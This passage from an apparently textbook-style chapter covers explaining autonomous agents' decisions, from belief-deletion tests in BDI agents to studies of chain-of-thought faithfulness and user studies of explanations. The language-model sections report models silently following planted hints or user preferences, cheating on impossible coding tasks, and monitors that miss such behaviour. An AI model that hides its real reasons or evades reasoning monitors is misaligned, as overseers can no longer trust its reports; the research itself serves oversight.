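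### Deleting a belief and choosing again

In *Towards Engineering Explainable Autonomous Systems*, Winikoff distinguishes contrastive questions from counterfactual ones. Someone who asks a contrastive question, such as "Why the detour instead of the corridor?", wants to know what led to one outcome rather than the other. "What would you have done without the spill report?" is counterfactual, because the person asking supposes a difference in the circumstances and wants to know what the outcome would have been.

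A program can answer the counterfactual question by experiment, provided that it kept a decision record:

1. Restore the beliefs, options, costs and selection rule from the record.
2. Run the choice unchanged and check that it produces the recorded action.
3. Delete one observation or belief, and recalculate everything that rested on it.
4. Run the choice again with everything else the same.
5. If the action changes, the deleted entry made a difference.

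Step 2 is easy to skip, but it checks whether an unchanged run reproduces the original action. If it doesn't, either the record is incomplete or the program chooses partly at random. If the program chooses partly at random, the investigator has to run each version many times and compare how often each action comes up.

For the robot that took the detour after one spill report, the test gives these results:

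| Entry deleted | Probability of a spill | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.32 | Detour |
| Spill report | 0.05 | Drive on |
| "The detour is open" | 0.32 | Drive on |
| Battery level | 0.32 | Detour |

Without the report, the program again ranks driving on above the detour. It doesn't use the battery level to compare the routes, so deleting that belief changes nothing. Deleting "the detour is open" changes the action because the program then treats the detour as closed, and with no operator on duty, the corridor is the only option left. The report was the robot's reason for leaving the corridor, while the open detour only made leaving possible. The test can't distinguish these roles, but the goal-plan tree can because it separates the conditions that made an action available from the reasons for choosing it.

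Investigators can test penalties in the same way. With the same beliefs, the robot would have driven on if the penalty for driving through a spill had been less than about 31 minutes instead of 100. A manager who thinks the robot is too cautious should check both that figure and the spill detector.

The result also depends on what replaces the deleted entry. Suppose the investigator swaps the report for a weaker one, only three times as likely with a spill as without one. The odds of a spill become 3 to 19, a probability of 0.14, and the robot still takes the detour. The robot needed some report, though not one as strong as the original, so it would be wrong to conclude that the report made no difference. It is safer to try several replacements and record which ones change the action.

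Rerunning the choice with one belief changed can correct the list of factors that the tree method produces. Jo's six factors include Ann's absence, so suppose we rerun the choice with Jo believing that Ann is in her office. If Jo prefers office coffee to kitchen coffee, Jo now goes to the office, so Ann's absence mattered. If Jo prefers kitchen coffee, the choice stays the same, so Ann's absence was irrelevant. The tree method lists Ann's absence in both cases because it never compares the chosen option with one that was unavailable.

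### When deletion gives the wrong answer

Courts use a similar test to decide whether an act caused an injury. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) calls it the but-for test, under which an act is a cause if the injury would not have occurred without it. The paper also describes cases in which the test fails, such as a forest fire that starts when lightning strikes and an arsonist drops a match. Either one alone would have started the fire, so removing just one would not have prevented it, and neither counts as a cause under the test.

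This problem arises when the delivery robot has two independent spill reports. Together they put the probability of a spill at 0.81. If the investigator deletes either one, the probability falls to 0.32, which is well above the tipping point of 0.10, so the robot still takes the detour. Tested one at a time, both reports appear irrelevant. If the investigator deletes both, the probability returns to 0.05 and the robot drives on. Testing reports one at a time therefore makes each look less important as more of them support the same belief.

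*Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (Woydt, Kersting and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition that handles such cases. A set of facts caused an outcome if changing all of them would have changed the outcome and changing only some of them would not. The investigator may hold other facts as they actually were while making the change. By this definition, the two reports jointly caused the detour.

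An investigator may also want to know how much each report contributed. Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, describe an older formula for this, the degree of responsibility:

responsibility = 1 ÷ (*k* + 1),

where *k* is the number of other facts that have to change before the outcome depends on the one in question. A single spill report has responsibility 1, because nothing else has to change. With two reports, one has to go before the other becomes decisive, so each has responsibility 1/2. With three, each has 1/3. The formula counts facts without weighing them, so it would not reflect that one detector was much more reliable than another.

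The but-for test also fails when one reason stops the program from reaching a second. Urbaniak and colleagues imagine a bank that checks the credit scores of men and rejects everyone else outright. The bank rejects Alice, who has a bad score. If she had been a man, the bank would have checked her score and rejected her anyway. If her score had been good, the bank would still have rejected her without looking at it. The but-for test therefore counts neither her gender nor her credit score as a cause, though the bank plainly rejected her for her gender.

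The remedy is to hold fixed a fact about what actually happened, in this case that Alice never failed a credit check. A man who had not failed a credit check would have received the loan, so her gender was a cause of the denial. The same reasoning does not make her credit score a cause, because improving it would change nothing while she remained a woman.

Deleting beliefs one at a time and rerunning the program can miss the belief that led to an action. This could easily happen with a hospital robot. Suppose its program checks for closed corridors before it considers spills, and a manager has closed a corridor where someone has also reported a spill. The program finds the closure and takes a detour without calculating the risk from the spill. If an investigator deleted either belief and reran the program, the robot would still take the detour because of the other one, even though the closure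 led to the original decision. A good decision record identifies the closure as the cause without any reruns, because it shows that the program rejected the corridor as closed and never calculated the risk from the spill.

Trying every combination of deletions quickly becomes impractical. Twenty beliefs allow 20 single deletions and 190 pairs, but over a million combinations in all. Woydt and colleagues give a procedure that provably finds every cause under their definition. In tests on random models with yes-or-no variables, it was practical for up to 15 variables. Urbaniak and colleagues instead draw a random sample of combinations and score each candidate. This works for much larger models but can miss a rare combination that matters. For a BDI agent, it makes sense to take a shortlist of beliefs from the goal-plan tree and try deleting them singly and in pairs. The shortlist should also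 include the observations behind each belief, since the two spill reports would otherwise appear as the single belief that the floor is wet.

### Finding where two accounts part

Deleting a belief helps only someone who knows which belief to question. Often a nurse knows only that she expected the robot in the corridor and it didn't come. Dennis and Oren (2022), in *Explaining BDI agent behaviour through dialogue*, designed a conversation for this situation. Each side has its own account of the agent's plans, their order of priority, the agent's beliefs at each moment and the observations it received. In the conversation, the two sides look for a point where their accounts differ.

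An explanation starts with a question about why an action did or did not happen. The system answers a question about an action with the plan that contained it. If the listener questions the plan, the system gives the beliefs that the plan required. If the listener questions a belief, the system gives the observation that produced it or an earlier plan that added it. At each step, the listener can accept the reply, question it or offer a different account.

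In one of their examples, a rover has stopped at a waypoint instead of driving on to drill for a sample. The human asks why it did not drive on, and the rover asks why it should have. The human names a plan that requires the rover to be at the waypoint, to have the goal of moving on, and to believe that the terrain is safe. They agree about the waypoint and the goal, but the human thinks the terrain has been safe since time step 6. Their disagreement comes entirely from the rover's observation at step 15 that the terrain was no longer safe.

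In another example, the human expected a robot to inspect a wall, but it inspected some barrels instead. The human and the robot agreed on all the relevant beliefs. However, the human assumed that the wall took priority, whereas the robot's program ranked the two tasks equally. Deleting beliefs one at a time would never have revealed this mistake, because it concerned the program's priorities.

Dennis and Oren proved that every such dialogue ends. They also proved that if the two accounts disagree about an action, some dialogue reaches a plan, priority or observation behind the disagreement. In practice, many dialogues spent time on points both sides agreed on, and Dennis and Oren picked their examples out of a large number because those ones made sense. They therefore suggest that each side question only what it disputes. The "human" in their tests was a second program, which always applied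 its plans correctly and forgot nothing. A tired nurse might misapply a plan or forget something, and the dialogue cannot detect a slip in her reasoning. It still suits her question better than a list of factors does, because it can reveal what she got wrong as well as what the robot believed.

### Explaining one moment in a long run

A goal-plan tree describes an agent's plans in general, so it contains an action only once even if the agent performs it many times. But an accident investigator needs to know why the agent acted on one particular occasion. *AgentSpeaX* (Winikoff, Daoui and colleagues, 2026), a system for agents written in AgentSpeak, uses a log of the plans that actually ran and attaches a time to each factor in its explanations.

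One demonstration uses a cleaning robot that checks one location after another and carries any rubbish to a bin. The explanation of why the robot picked up rubbish at step 2 includes its belief at step 2 that there was rubbish at its location, its belief at step 1 that there was none, and the goals it was pursuing, each labelled with the step at which the robot adopted it. The belief from step 1 is included because it led the robot to move on to the next location, where it found the rubbish. Without the times, the two beliefs would contradict each other.

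AgentSpeaX also lets other programs ask for reasons, through the messages AskWhy and TellWhy. A second delivery robot could use them to find out why the first avoided the corridor, and then decide whether the reason applied to its own trip.

The prototype has gaps that matter for the delivery robot. Winikoff and colleagues translated the log into the explainer's format by hand. Their prototype does not yet fully handle plans triggered by a change of belief, such as the robot's plan to recharge when its battery runs low. The explainer also follows only simple rules from one belief to another, so it might report that the floor was wet without tracing that belief back to a reflection. A truth maintenance system could supply the missing steps.

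Tracing a belief back can also show that one module chose an action by reasoning correctly from a false belief produced by another. In his earlier paper on engineering such systems, Winikoff imagines a self-driving car that has hit a pedestrian. An investigator asks why it did not stop, and the car replies that another car was close behind and that it could not perform an alternative manoeuvre. The investigator asks about the manoeuvre and eventually learns that the image-processing module had not recognised the pedestrian as human because packages hid part of their body.

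Winikoff proposes giving each component its own recorder and explainer, with a single interface that passes each question to the right explainer. The explanation of a choice would contain links to the components that supplied the beliefs behind it. "Why didn't you do Y?" is harder to route than "Why did you do X?" because no component carried out Y, so the system has to work out which component might have chosen it.

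### The same reasons for different readers

A developer looking for a fault and a nurse waiting for medicines may ask about the same detour but need different answers. In *The "Why did you do that?" Button*, Koeman, Dennis and colleagues adapted a debugging tool for people like the nurse. Their program logs events such as belief changes, plan selections and actions. To answer a question, it works backwards through the log, leaves out internal steps, and uses a dictionary to translate logical notation into ordinary language. For example, `corridor(wet)` might become "the corridor is wet". The program can also follow an agent that switches between several plans, where the event just before an action may belong to a different task.

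Yan, Burattini and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-level Explainability Framework for Engineering and Understanding BDI Agents*, propose three levels of explanation built from one log. For the delivery robot, they might look like this:

| Level | Reader | Explanation of the detour |
|---|---|---|
| Implementation | Developer | The second plan for `+!reach_ward` was applicable and came first in the file among those that were |
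| Design | Designer | The robot intended to take the detour because it had the goal of reaching the ward |
| Domain | Nurse | The medicines are late because there may be a spill in the corridor |

The program translates events at each level into events at the level above. The rule for finding a cause can also differ between levels. At the implementation level, Yan and colleagues explain an event by the nearest goal it served. At the design level, they explain it by the nearest event that caused it, so an intention explains an action and a goal explains the intention. Their prototype covers only these two levels. The domain level, which a nurse needs, requires someone to describe what the hospital wants from the robot in the hospital's own terms, and a log of plans and events doesn't contain that description.

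### Explaining a system from the outside

All these methods need access to the agent's plans or logs. A regulator studying a company's self-driving car may have only recordings of how it drove. *Explaining Agent Intentions* (Montese, 2026) describes a method for this case, which Montese and her colleagues applied to data from real driving scenes. She argues that an explanation should identify causes and also work in a conversation, which requires it to be short, relevant and reliable.

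The method divides the car's behavior into situations and actions, and counts how often each action leads from one situation to another. The researchers list goals that the car might have, such as letting a pedestrian cross. The car's "intention" to achieve a goal is the probability that it will achieve it, given its current situation. If a car brakes hard when another vehicle cuts in, and braking makes it much more likely to avoid a collision, the explanation is that it braked to avoid one.

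This shows what the car was trying to do but gives no evidence of what it believed. A car that brakes because it mistakes a shadow for a vehicle looks just like one that brakes out of general caution. The probability can also be high because the outcome was easy to reach. A robot in a corridor with one exit will probably leave by it, whatever its goals. Montese is working on a way to separate the agent's aim from the ease of reaching the outcome, by calculating how likely the outcome would be if the agent directed every action towards it. She also asks whether explanations can remain reliable once an agent contains a language model.

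## Testing the explanations of systems built on language models

Unlike a BDI agent, an agent built on a language model usually has no record from which to explain its actions. If a language model controls the delivery robot and a nurse asks why it took the detour, the model produces its answer the same way it produced the decision, by continuing the preceding text. A false reason would sound as convincing as a true one, so the model's explanations need to be tested for faithfulness, meaning whether they name what actually produced the choice.

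How to test an explanation depends on what kind it is. One kind is reasoning text, or chain of thought, which the model generates before it acts. This text becomes part of the model's input, so it can affect the action.

An explanation requested after an action cannot have affected that action. The model writes it from whatever it can still read of the conversation, and the question itself can change the answer. In one experiment, researchers asked a model at several points in a guessing game which secret it had chosen. Its answers drifted, and the researchers concluded that its belief had changed. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) objects that the questions may have caused some of the drift, because their wording affects what a model is likely to write next.

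A summary of a separate belief store is easier to check. If the store gives a spill a probability of 0.32 and the summary states that the floor was wet, anyone can compare the two. The builder still has to test whether the model used the store.

### The hint test

Nobody can simply look up what influenced a model's answer, so researchers add an influence of their own and check whether the model mentions it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, describes the procedure, which follows an earlier study by Anthropic:

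1. Give the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Give it the same question with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a note that a Stanford professor favours C.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer.
4. Read the reasoning text in those cases and count how often it acknowledges the hint.

If the text works through the question and reaches C without mentioning the professor, it has probably left out the reason for the answer.

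In Anthropic's study, from 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned a hint it had used 25% of the time, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Both models are now well behind the best. Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, and found 10,276 answers that had switched to the hinted option. The reasoning text acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and the size of the model explained almost none of the difference. The kind of hint mattered more:

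| What the hint told the model | Share of reasoning texts that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| It had given this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| This answer comes from a stolen answer key | 79.4% |

These figures don't show that models improved between 2025 and 2026. DeepSeek-R1 was in both studies and scored 74.8% in the second. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a looser definition of acknowledgment and possible updates to the model.

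The results also depend on the judge. Young's main figures come from a language model that judged whether the answer depended on the hint. A second method started with a keyword search and accepted any matching mention. It gave 82.6% overall and 97.3% for the professor hint, compared with the language model's 53.9% for that hint. A text would pass the keyword search but could fail with the stricter judge if it mentioned the professor, included a promise to work the problem out independently and then reached the professor's answer.

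Young also searched the reasoning text and the final answer separately for keywords. On average, the reasoning text mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of cases and the final answer in 28.6%. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets this gap as suppression, but short answers leave out most things anyway. Either way, a nurse who sees only the robot's reply has much weaker evidence than an engineer who can read the stored reasoning.

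Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) report the newest figures in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*. They tested eleven models, including closed models from 2026 such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on difficult science questions with a wrong answer planted in a tag as a hint. They used only questions that each model could usually answer, because a model may rely more on a hint when it can't work out the answer. They also measured how often each model chose the planted answer when there was no hint, and subtracted this from the share of questions on which it followed the hint without mentioning it.

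The result was 38 percentage points for GPT-5.5 and only 3 for gpt-oss-120b. GPT-5.5 was not especially likely to follow hints, but when it did, it was the least likely to mention them. Gemini 3 Flash followed hints most often and ranked in the middle for mentioning them. A builder therefore needs to measure both how often a hint changes the action and how often the text then fails to mention the hint.

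### Asking the model directly

*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) tried a seemingly simpler method, asking the model what influenced it, with 11 models available in December 2025 and 9,154 trials. The models mentioned a hint unprompted in 20.7% of trials. The rate was 2% for GPT-5.2 and 48.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These figures include trials in which the model ignored the hint, so they are not comparable with Anthropic's 25% and 39%.

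Mehta then asked the models whether they had noticed any hints and whether the hints had influenced them. In 99.4% of trials, they said they had noticed one. Mehta concludes that models see hints and choose not to report them, but the evidence is weak. The hint was still in the conversation when the model answered, and the question implied that there was one. Mehta acknowledges that this may have inflated the figure.

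The answers were less helpful in the cases that matter most, the 382 trials in which a model chose the hinted wrong answer without mentioning the hint. When asked, the models acknowledged the hint in 65 of these trials, and the study counts the other 317 as denials. Models hardly ever denied noticing a hint, so most of the 317 were presumably denials that it had influenced them. Some of these denials may have been true, because a model can also choose a wrong answer without a hint.

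Mehta also instructed models to check for hints and report any they found. The models reported every hint in the main experiment and 85% to 90% of hints in a later one, but they also reported hints in 150 of 220 trials that had none. A delivery robot with such an instruction might tell the nurse about influences that never existed. In another experiment, models given the instruction were less accurate (27.7% rather than 43.6%) and followed hints more often (53.2% rather than 29.5%), though differences between the questions may account for part of this. Telling models that someone was monitoring their reasoning made no significant difference.

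### Influences that arrive through tools

A delivery robot is more likely to read in the ward's messages that the head nurse dislikes robots in the main corridor than to receive a note containing the right answer. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, studied this kind of influence in 15 open-weight models. They asked the models questions without a settled answer, such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees, and supplied evidence of the user's views. The evidence appeared in either the user's message or the result of a tool call, as either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer those views.

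To limit coincidences, Gema and colleagues counted only cases in which the same model took no firm position without the evidence. They also checked whether the reasoning text contained an explicit decision to tailor the answer to the user's views, since merely mentioning those views was not enough.

All 15 models stated this decision less often when the evidence came through a tool, and also when they had to infer the preference. They followed the preference without saying so in 3 to 21 percentage points more of their answers when the evidence came from a tool result than when it came from a user message. Gema and colleagues then instructed the models to name the source of each piece of information and say how it had shaped the answer. This narrowed the gap for seven models but widened it for four. For four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the models became less open about evidence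 in the user's message.

The gpt-oss models often followed the user's preference and rarely stated that they were doing so, although gpt-oss-120b was among the best at mentioning hints in the studies by Young and by Dhoot and colleagues. A good score on the standard hint test may therefore be a poor guide to how a model will treat the ward's messages.

### Useful without being complete

*CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) argues from results like these that reasoning text is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability, and warns against relying on it in fields such as medicine. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) replies that some reasoning text that seems unfaithful is instead incomplete, since a text can leave out one influence and still be right about the others.

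Whether this matters depends on the reader. Suppose the robot writes in its reasoning that a spill has been reported but the medicines are late, so it will drive through the corridor anyway. It doesn't mention that the prompt listed the corridor first, which also affected the choice. This is an incomplete explanation, but it gives an overseer enough reason to stop the robot. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) takes this view and examines whether the text contains enough information for developers to monitor a model. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, suggests treating reasoning text as a scratchpad that the model uses for memory and planning, rather than as an account of how it thinks.

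The scratchpad is most informative when the model needs it to reach its answer. A language model makes one pass through its network for each token, or small piece of text, that it produces, and a single pass can do only a limited amount of calculation. For a longer calculation, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. The robot might be able to choose between two routes in one pass, but to compare twenty routes with different delays it would probably have to write out the sums. An overseer could then read the sums the choice depended on.

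Other researchers had put forward this argument in 2025, with evidence only from Google's Gemini models. Dhoot and colleagues tested it by replacing the plain hint with one that the model had to work out, for example by solving an arithmetic expression. Most models then gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint only slightly more often than they would have chosen that answer anyway. The clearest exception was Qwen3.5-122B, which did so 17 percentage points above its baseline, although it received a different kind of puzzle. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many of these hints but almost always disclosed them in its text. The experiment can't show whether models failed to work out the hints or were less inclined to use them once they had to reason in writing.

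One model may need to write out a calculation that another can do without written working. When Dhoot and colleagues made models immediately answer multiplication problems with large numbers, GPT-5.5 lost 44 to 56 percentage points of accuracy, but Claude Opus 4.8 lost at most 12. Builders therefore have to measure whether their own model needs written working for their task. Models also tended to write out their working even when they didn't need to. This helps overseers, but further training could change it because nothing forces the models to do it.

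OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues) directly measures how useful reasoning text is to an overseer. A language model, the monitor, reads what another model has written and predicts some property of that model's behaviour. Some tests add an influence, as the hint test does. Others use mathematics and physics problems for which experts have listed every known route to the solution, and the monitor has to find one of these routes in the text. A third group includes impossible programming tasks, where a model can pass the automatic checks only by cheating, which the monitor has to detect.

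They score a monitor by multiplying the share of real cases it catches by the share of harmless cases it leaves alone. A monitor that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0, and one that flips a coin scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Simple accuracy would be misleading for rare behaviour, because if the robot ignored a spill on one trip in a hundred, a monitor that never raised an alarm would be 99% accurate.

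OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that in almost every test, monitors did much better with the reasoning text than with only the model's actions and final answers. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. A developer could often replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons at length, and get similar ability and better monitoring, though this takes more computation. Asking the model follow-up questions also helped, especially when the monitor could read its reasoning about the question as well as its reply. This agrees with Young's finding that reasoning text discloses more than final answers do.

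OpenAI made these measurements, mostly on its own models and with its own models as monitors. The monitors also did poorly on a test of whether a model was siding with the user in a moral dispute. Gema and colleagues found a similar weakness. They measured how reliably a monitor scored answers that followed the user's preference above other answers, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their stronger monitor scored 0.71 to 0.73, and access to the reasoning text had added at most 0.02. Reading the robot's reasoning is therefore more likely to reveal cheating on a task than a route chosen to please the head nurse.

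Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a report for the UK AI Security Institute, that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

### Checks from inside the model

A builder with access to the network can compare the text with the model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it runs. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, studied gpt-oss-20b as it moved through a small maze with a key and a locked door. They cut off its reasoning at many points, made it choose a move immediately, and recorded which move it preferred. In the median case, this preference stopped changing 49% of the way through the reasoning. In 753 cases, they could identify where the text announced a decision. In nearly all of these, the preference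 had settled earlier, typically by more than 500 tokens.

So about half of the text came after the choice had settled. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) notes that other researchers call such text "performative". This later text may still state the right reasons, but it did not change the move. Earlier text did affect the choice. When Okcu and colleagues inserted reasoning from a different decision, the model's forced choice followed the inserted text.

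Like Sobotka and colleagues in the games described earlier, they trained probes to read facts from the activations, such as the agent's position. Before the model began to reason, a probe could detect with 100% accuracy whether the agent had the key. But editing activations during the reasoning had only a limited effect on the move, so a model may not use the information that a probe finds. *Not One Belief* (2026) adds that probes for whether a statement is true often fail on new kinds of data, and that a probe can learn the task itself instead of revealing what the model represents.

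Other methods translate activations into sentences. An activation oracle, the subject of *Activation Oracles* (2025), is usually a copy of the model trained further to answer questions about activations. An engineer could ask it whether the robot's model represents the floor as wet. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that such oracles can fail to detect particular concepts. A natural language autoencoder works without questions and uses two models. As *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains, one model describes an activation in a short text, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from that text. Training rewards both models for close reconstructions.

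According to *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), these descriptions were readable and informative for three of Anthropic's models but also contained verifiably false claims about what the model had read, and further training did not make such claims less frequent. A translation of the robot's activations therefore needs testing as much as its reasoning text does.

A model can also learn to report its own computations. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a hint, then removed the hint and recorded whether and how its answer changed. They trained a copy of the model to predict these results. Before training, the copy predicted 8.9% of the results exactly and rarely predicted a change, although about half the answers changed. After training, it predicted 83.4% exactly. A different model, Llama-3.1-8B,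 reached only 58.1% after training on the same task.

Li and colleagues take this as evidence that a model has privileged access to its own workings. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) objects that a model naturally handles its own internal format better than another model does, and that this need not involve introspection in the psychological sense. For a builder, the error rate matters more than this dispute. The trained model was still wrong about one time in six on short questions that it answered without written reasoning. Li and colleagues recommend checking such reports against more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

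### A test procedure for builders

A hospital's engineers could test the delivery robot's explanations as follows.

1. **List the influences that matter.** Include some that should affect the route, such as a spill report, and some that should not, such as the order of options in the prompt.
2. **Build pairs of situations that differ in one influence.** Deliver it as the robot would receive it in service. If staff preferences normally arrive through a message search, put them in the search results.
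3. **Run both versions many times.** Suppose the robot takes the detour in 20 of 100 runs without a note that the head nurse prefers it, and in 70 of 100 runs with the note. By the reasoning that Guan and colleagues use, the note caused at least 50 of the 70 detours, allowing for chance variation. If the rates are the same, try another influence.
4. **Count the omissions.** Have two different judges read the reasoning text, and check a sample by hand. If the text gives the note as a reason in 28 of the 70 detours, it left out a real cause in at least 22.
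5. **Count the false reports.** Give the judges texts from runs without the note as well, and tell them each time that the robot received it. This shows how often they see an influence that was not there.
6. **Test the reasons that the text does give.** *Position* (2026), a paper on training models to be consistent with themselves, describes changing the factors that the text called decisive and checking whether the behaviour changes accordingly, much as in the deletion test described earlier.
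7. **Test later explanations separately.** Ask the robot for its reasons in a copy of the conversation, so that the question can't affect its next action. Include runs without the influence, since a model may report one simply because somebody asked.
8. **Add internal checks if the network is accessible.** Score probes and trained explainers on the same runs, where the effect of the influence is already known.
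9. **Repeat the tests after any change to the model, prompt or tools.** When Dhoot and colleagues tested successive versions of OLMo 3, an open model, they found that one stage of training made it disclose hints more often and the next made it disclose them less.
10. **Decide what the text is good enough for.** If it reveals most dangerous choices but often omits staff preferences, engineers can use it as an alarm but should not give it to nurses as the reason for a detour. If nurses need a reliable reason, ordinary code should choose the route, as suggested earlier.

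## What explanations do for the people who receive them

A robot can give a nurse the true reason for a detour and still not help her understand it. It may list eight beliefs when she wanted one, or explain a turn she already understood. An explanation can also do harm if it persuades her to accept a choice based on a false belief. Researchers have tested explanations on people for all of these problems, and some of the results surprised them.

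### The terms people use for one another

Designers who explain a robot by its beliefs and goals are copying the way people explain themselves. Miller's survey *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes the psychologist Bertram Malle's account, which starts by distinguishing intentional from unintentional behaviour. If a nurse skids in the corridor, her colleagues cite a cause, the wet floor. If she avoids the corridor, they give her reasons, that she thought the floor was wet and didn't want to fall. A reason has to be something the person had in mind and has to make the action sensible from that person's point of view. People sometimes also explain what led to the reasons, such as a bad fall last winter.

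Malle counts beliefs, desires and valuings (likes and dislikes) as reasons, but people don't give all of them when they explain an action. Miller reports that they favour desires and leave out beliefs that are already clear to the listener.

Winikoff and colleagues adopted these terms for BDI agents because people already know them and should find them easy to follow. Miller, following de Graaf and Malle, further argues that people attribute human traits to machines and so expect machines to explain themselves in human terms. Gyevnar, Droop and colleagues (2025) found support for this in *People attribute purpose to autonomous vehicles when explaining their behavior*. Participants rated explanations of driving more highly the more these seemed to state a purpose, regardless of whether a person or a computer was driving. These ratings show which explanations people prefer, but other experiments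 are needed to test whether those explanations help them.

### When people want an explanation

Wachowiak, Fenn and colleagues (2024), in *When Do People Want an Explanation from a Robot?*, showed 186 people 16 videos of robots that succeeded, made errors or were unable to do a task. The participants then rated possible responses, such as an apology, a request for help or an explanation of why. The explanation was among the two highest-rated responses in every type of situation except when the robot acted normally and succeeded.

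The 2020 study *Reasons People Want Explanations After Unrecoverable Pre-Handover Failures* had 372 people watch a robot fail to hand over a cup that was slightly out of its reach. The researchers varied how much the robot's movements revealed. To their surprise, people wanted an explanation in every version, but the movements affected what they wanted to know. When the robot shook its head and kept its arm still, people wanted to know why it had disobeyed, and when it kept moving its arm, they wanted to know what it was trying to do.

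In *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025) asked people directly how much a robot's actions surprised them and whether they wanted an explanation. In their main example, someone tells a kitchen robot to put the used cups in the dishwasher, but it ignores the cups nearby and drives to the dishwasher. Thirty-three volunteers from universities read about several such situations and gave 120 responses. The odds that someone wanted an explanation rose by a factor of 3.3 with each extra point of surprise on a five-point scale. So if half of the people at one level of surprise want an explanation, about 77% of those one level higher do.

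Wang and colleagues turned this into a rule for BDI programs. For each action, the robot keeps a list of the actions its user expects next. When it adopts a plan, it checks whether each step is on the list for the step before. If a step isn't on that list, the robot explains it and adds it. Each user can have separate lists. A robot that starts with empty lists has to explain everything once, so designers can enter obvious sequences in advance, such as opening a door and going through it.

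Suppose the delivery robot's list for "approach the corridor" contains "enter the corridor" but not "turn into the detour". The robot explains the turn the first time and makes it silently from then on. But the list stores actions without their reasons. A nurse might hear on Monday that the robot turned because of a spill. If it makes the same turn on Tuesday because a manager has closed the corridor, it will say nothing, and she will probably assume there was another spill. Storing the reason with each entry would avoid this. Wang and colleagues have so far tried the rule only in a simulation, without users.

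### What to put in it

The kitchen volunteers also rated six kinds of explanation from 1 (not useful at all) to 5 (very useful):

| Content of the explanation | Average rating |
|---|---|
| The circumstances that mattered | 4.38 |
| Those circumstances and a redundant action | 4.06 |
| A long list of current beliefs | 3.88 |
| A long list of current intentions | 3.34 |
| Only the overall goal | 1.59 |
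| Only the action | 1.53 |

A second algorithm finds the circumstances that matter to an action by collecting the context conditions of the current plan and the plans above it. It then looks ahead for the next action that will change one of these conditions, and the explanation covers the steps up to that point. For the trip to the dishwasher, the explanation is that the dishwasher is closed and the robot is going over to open it.

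This works well when the robot is about to remove the obstacle. But the delivery robot's detour doesn't dry the corridor, so the algorithm would find no action that removes the obstacle and would list every remaining step of the trip. Padding of this kind lowered the ratings.

Explanations that gave goals did better in an older experiment. In *User Evaluated Explainable BDI Agents* (2010), Broekens, Harbers and colleagues asked 30 people to rate explanations of 11 steps in making pancakes. On average, explanations that gave the goal directly above the action in the goal-plan tree did slightly better than those that gave an enabling belief or the next step. This is compatible with the very low score for goals, because the goal directly above an action is specific, while the person who gave the order usually knows the overall goal already. Broekens and colleagues also found that the best kind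 of explanation depended on the action, and that every action seemed to need at least one element besides the goal.

Neither experiment included preferences, but Winikoff and Sidorenko (2023) found in *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour* that they matter a great deal. Participants ranked five explanations of why a phone assistant bought a bus ticket for someone who usually walks or cycles home. Their favourite combined beliefs with a preference: there was no bicycle, there was money for a ticket, and the bus was the quickest option, which the assistant believed mattered most to the user. Including a preference multiplied the odds that people would favour an explanation by 11, compared with about 2.3 for beliefs and 1.7 for goals. Stating that one step was needed for a later one cut the odds by two thirds, but only one explanation did this, and it was also the longest,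 so its length may have been the problem. These results all come from five explanations of a single scenario.

An explanation has to state the preference concretely. In an earlier survey of 109 people about the coffee example, the claim that this was the best coffee available came last in two of three groups. Explanations that compared the options did well, such as saying the coffee was better than the kitchen's and cheaper than the shop's. For the delivery robot, a concrete explanation would be "a spill would delay the medicines much longer than the ten-minute detour" rather than "this was the best route".

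### Full answers, short answers and silence

Winikoff tested the short contrastive answers described earlier with participants recruited online. He received 161 responses and excluded 30 people who failed at least one attention check and another 27 who answered two sets of questions about trust inconsistently. This left 104 people, or about 35 in each of three groups. Everyone read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, in three situations each. One group read only what the machine did, another also read a full explanation, and the third also read a contrastive explanation.

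When the robot mixed the batter by hand, for example, the full explanation was that it wanted to make pancake mix, wanted to make pancakes and had no mixer. The contrastive explanation was just that it had no mixer. After the third situation for each machine, participants answered questions about their trust in it on a five-point scale:

| Explanation | Median trust, pancake robot | Median trust, rescue drone |
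|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 3.5 | 3.67 |
| None | 3.33 | 3.5 |
| Full | 3.0 or 3.17 | 3.17 or 3.0 |

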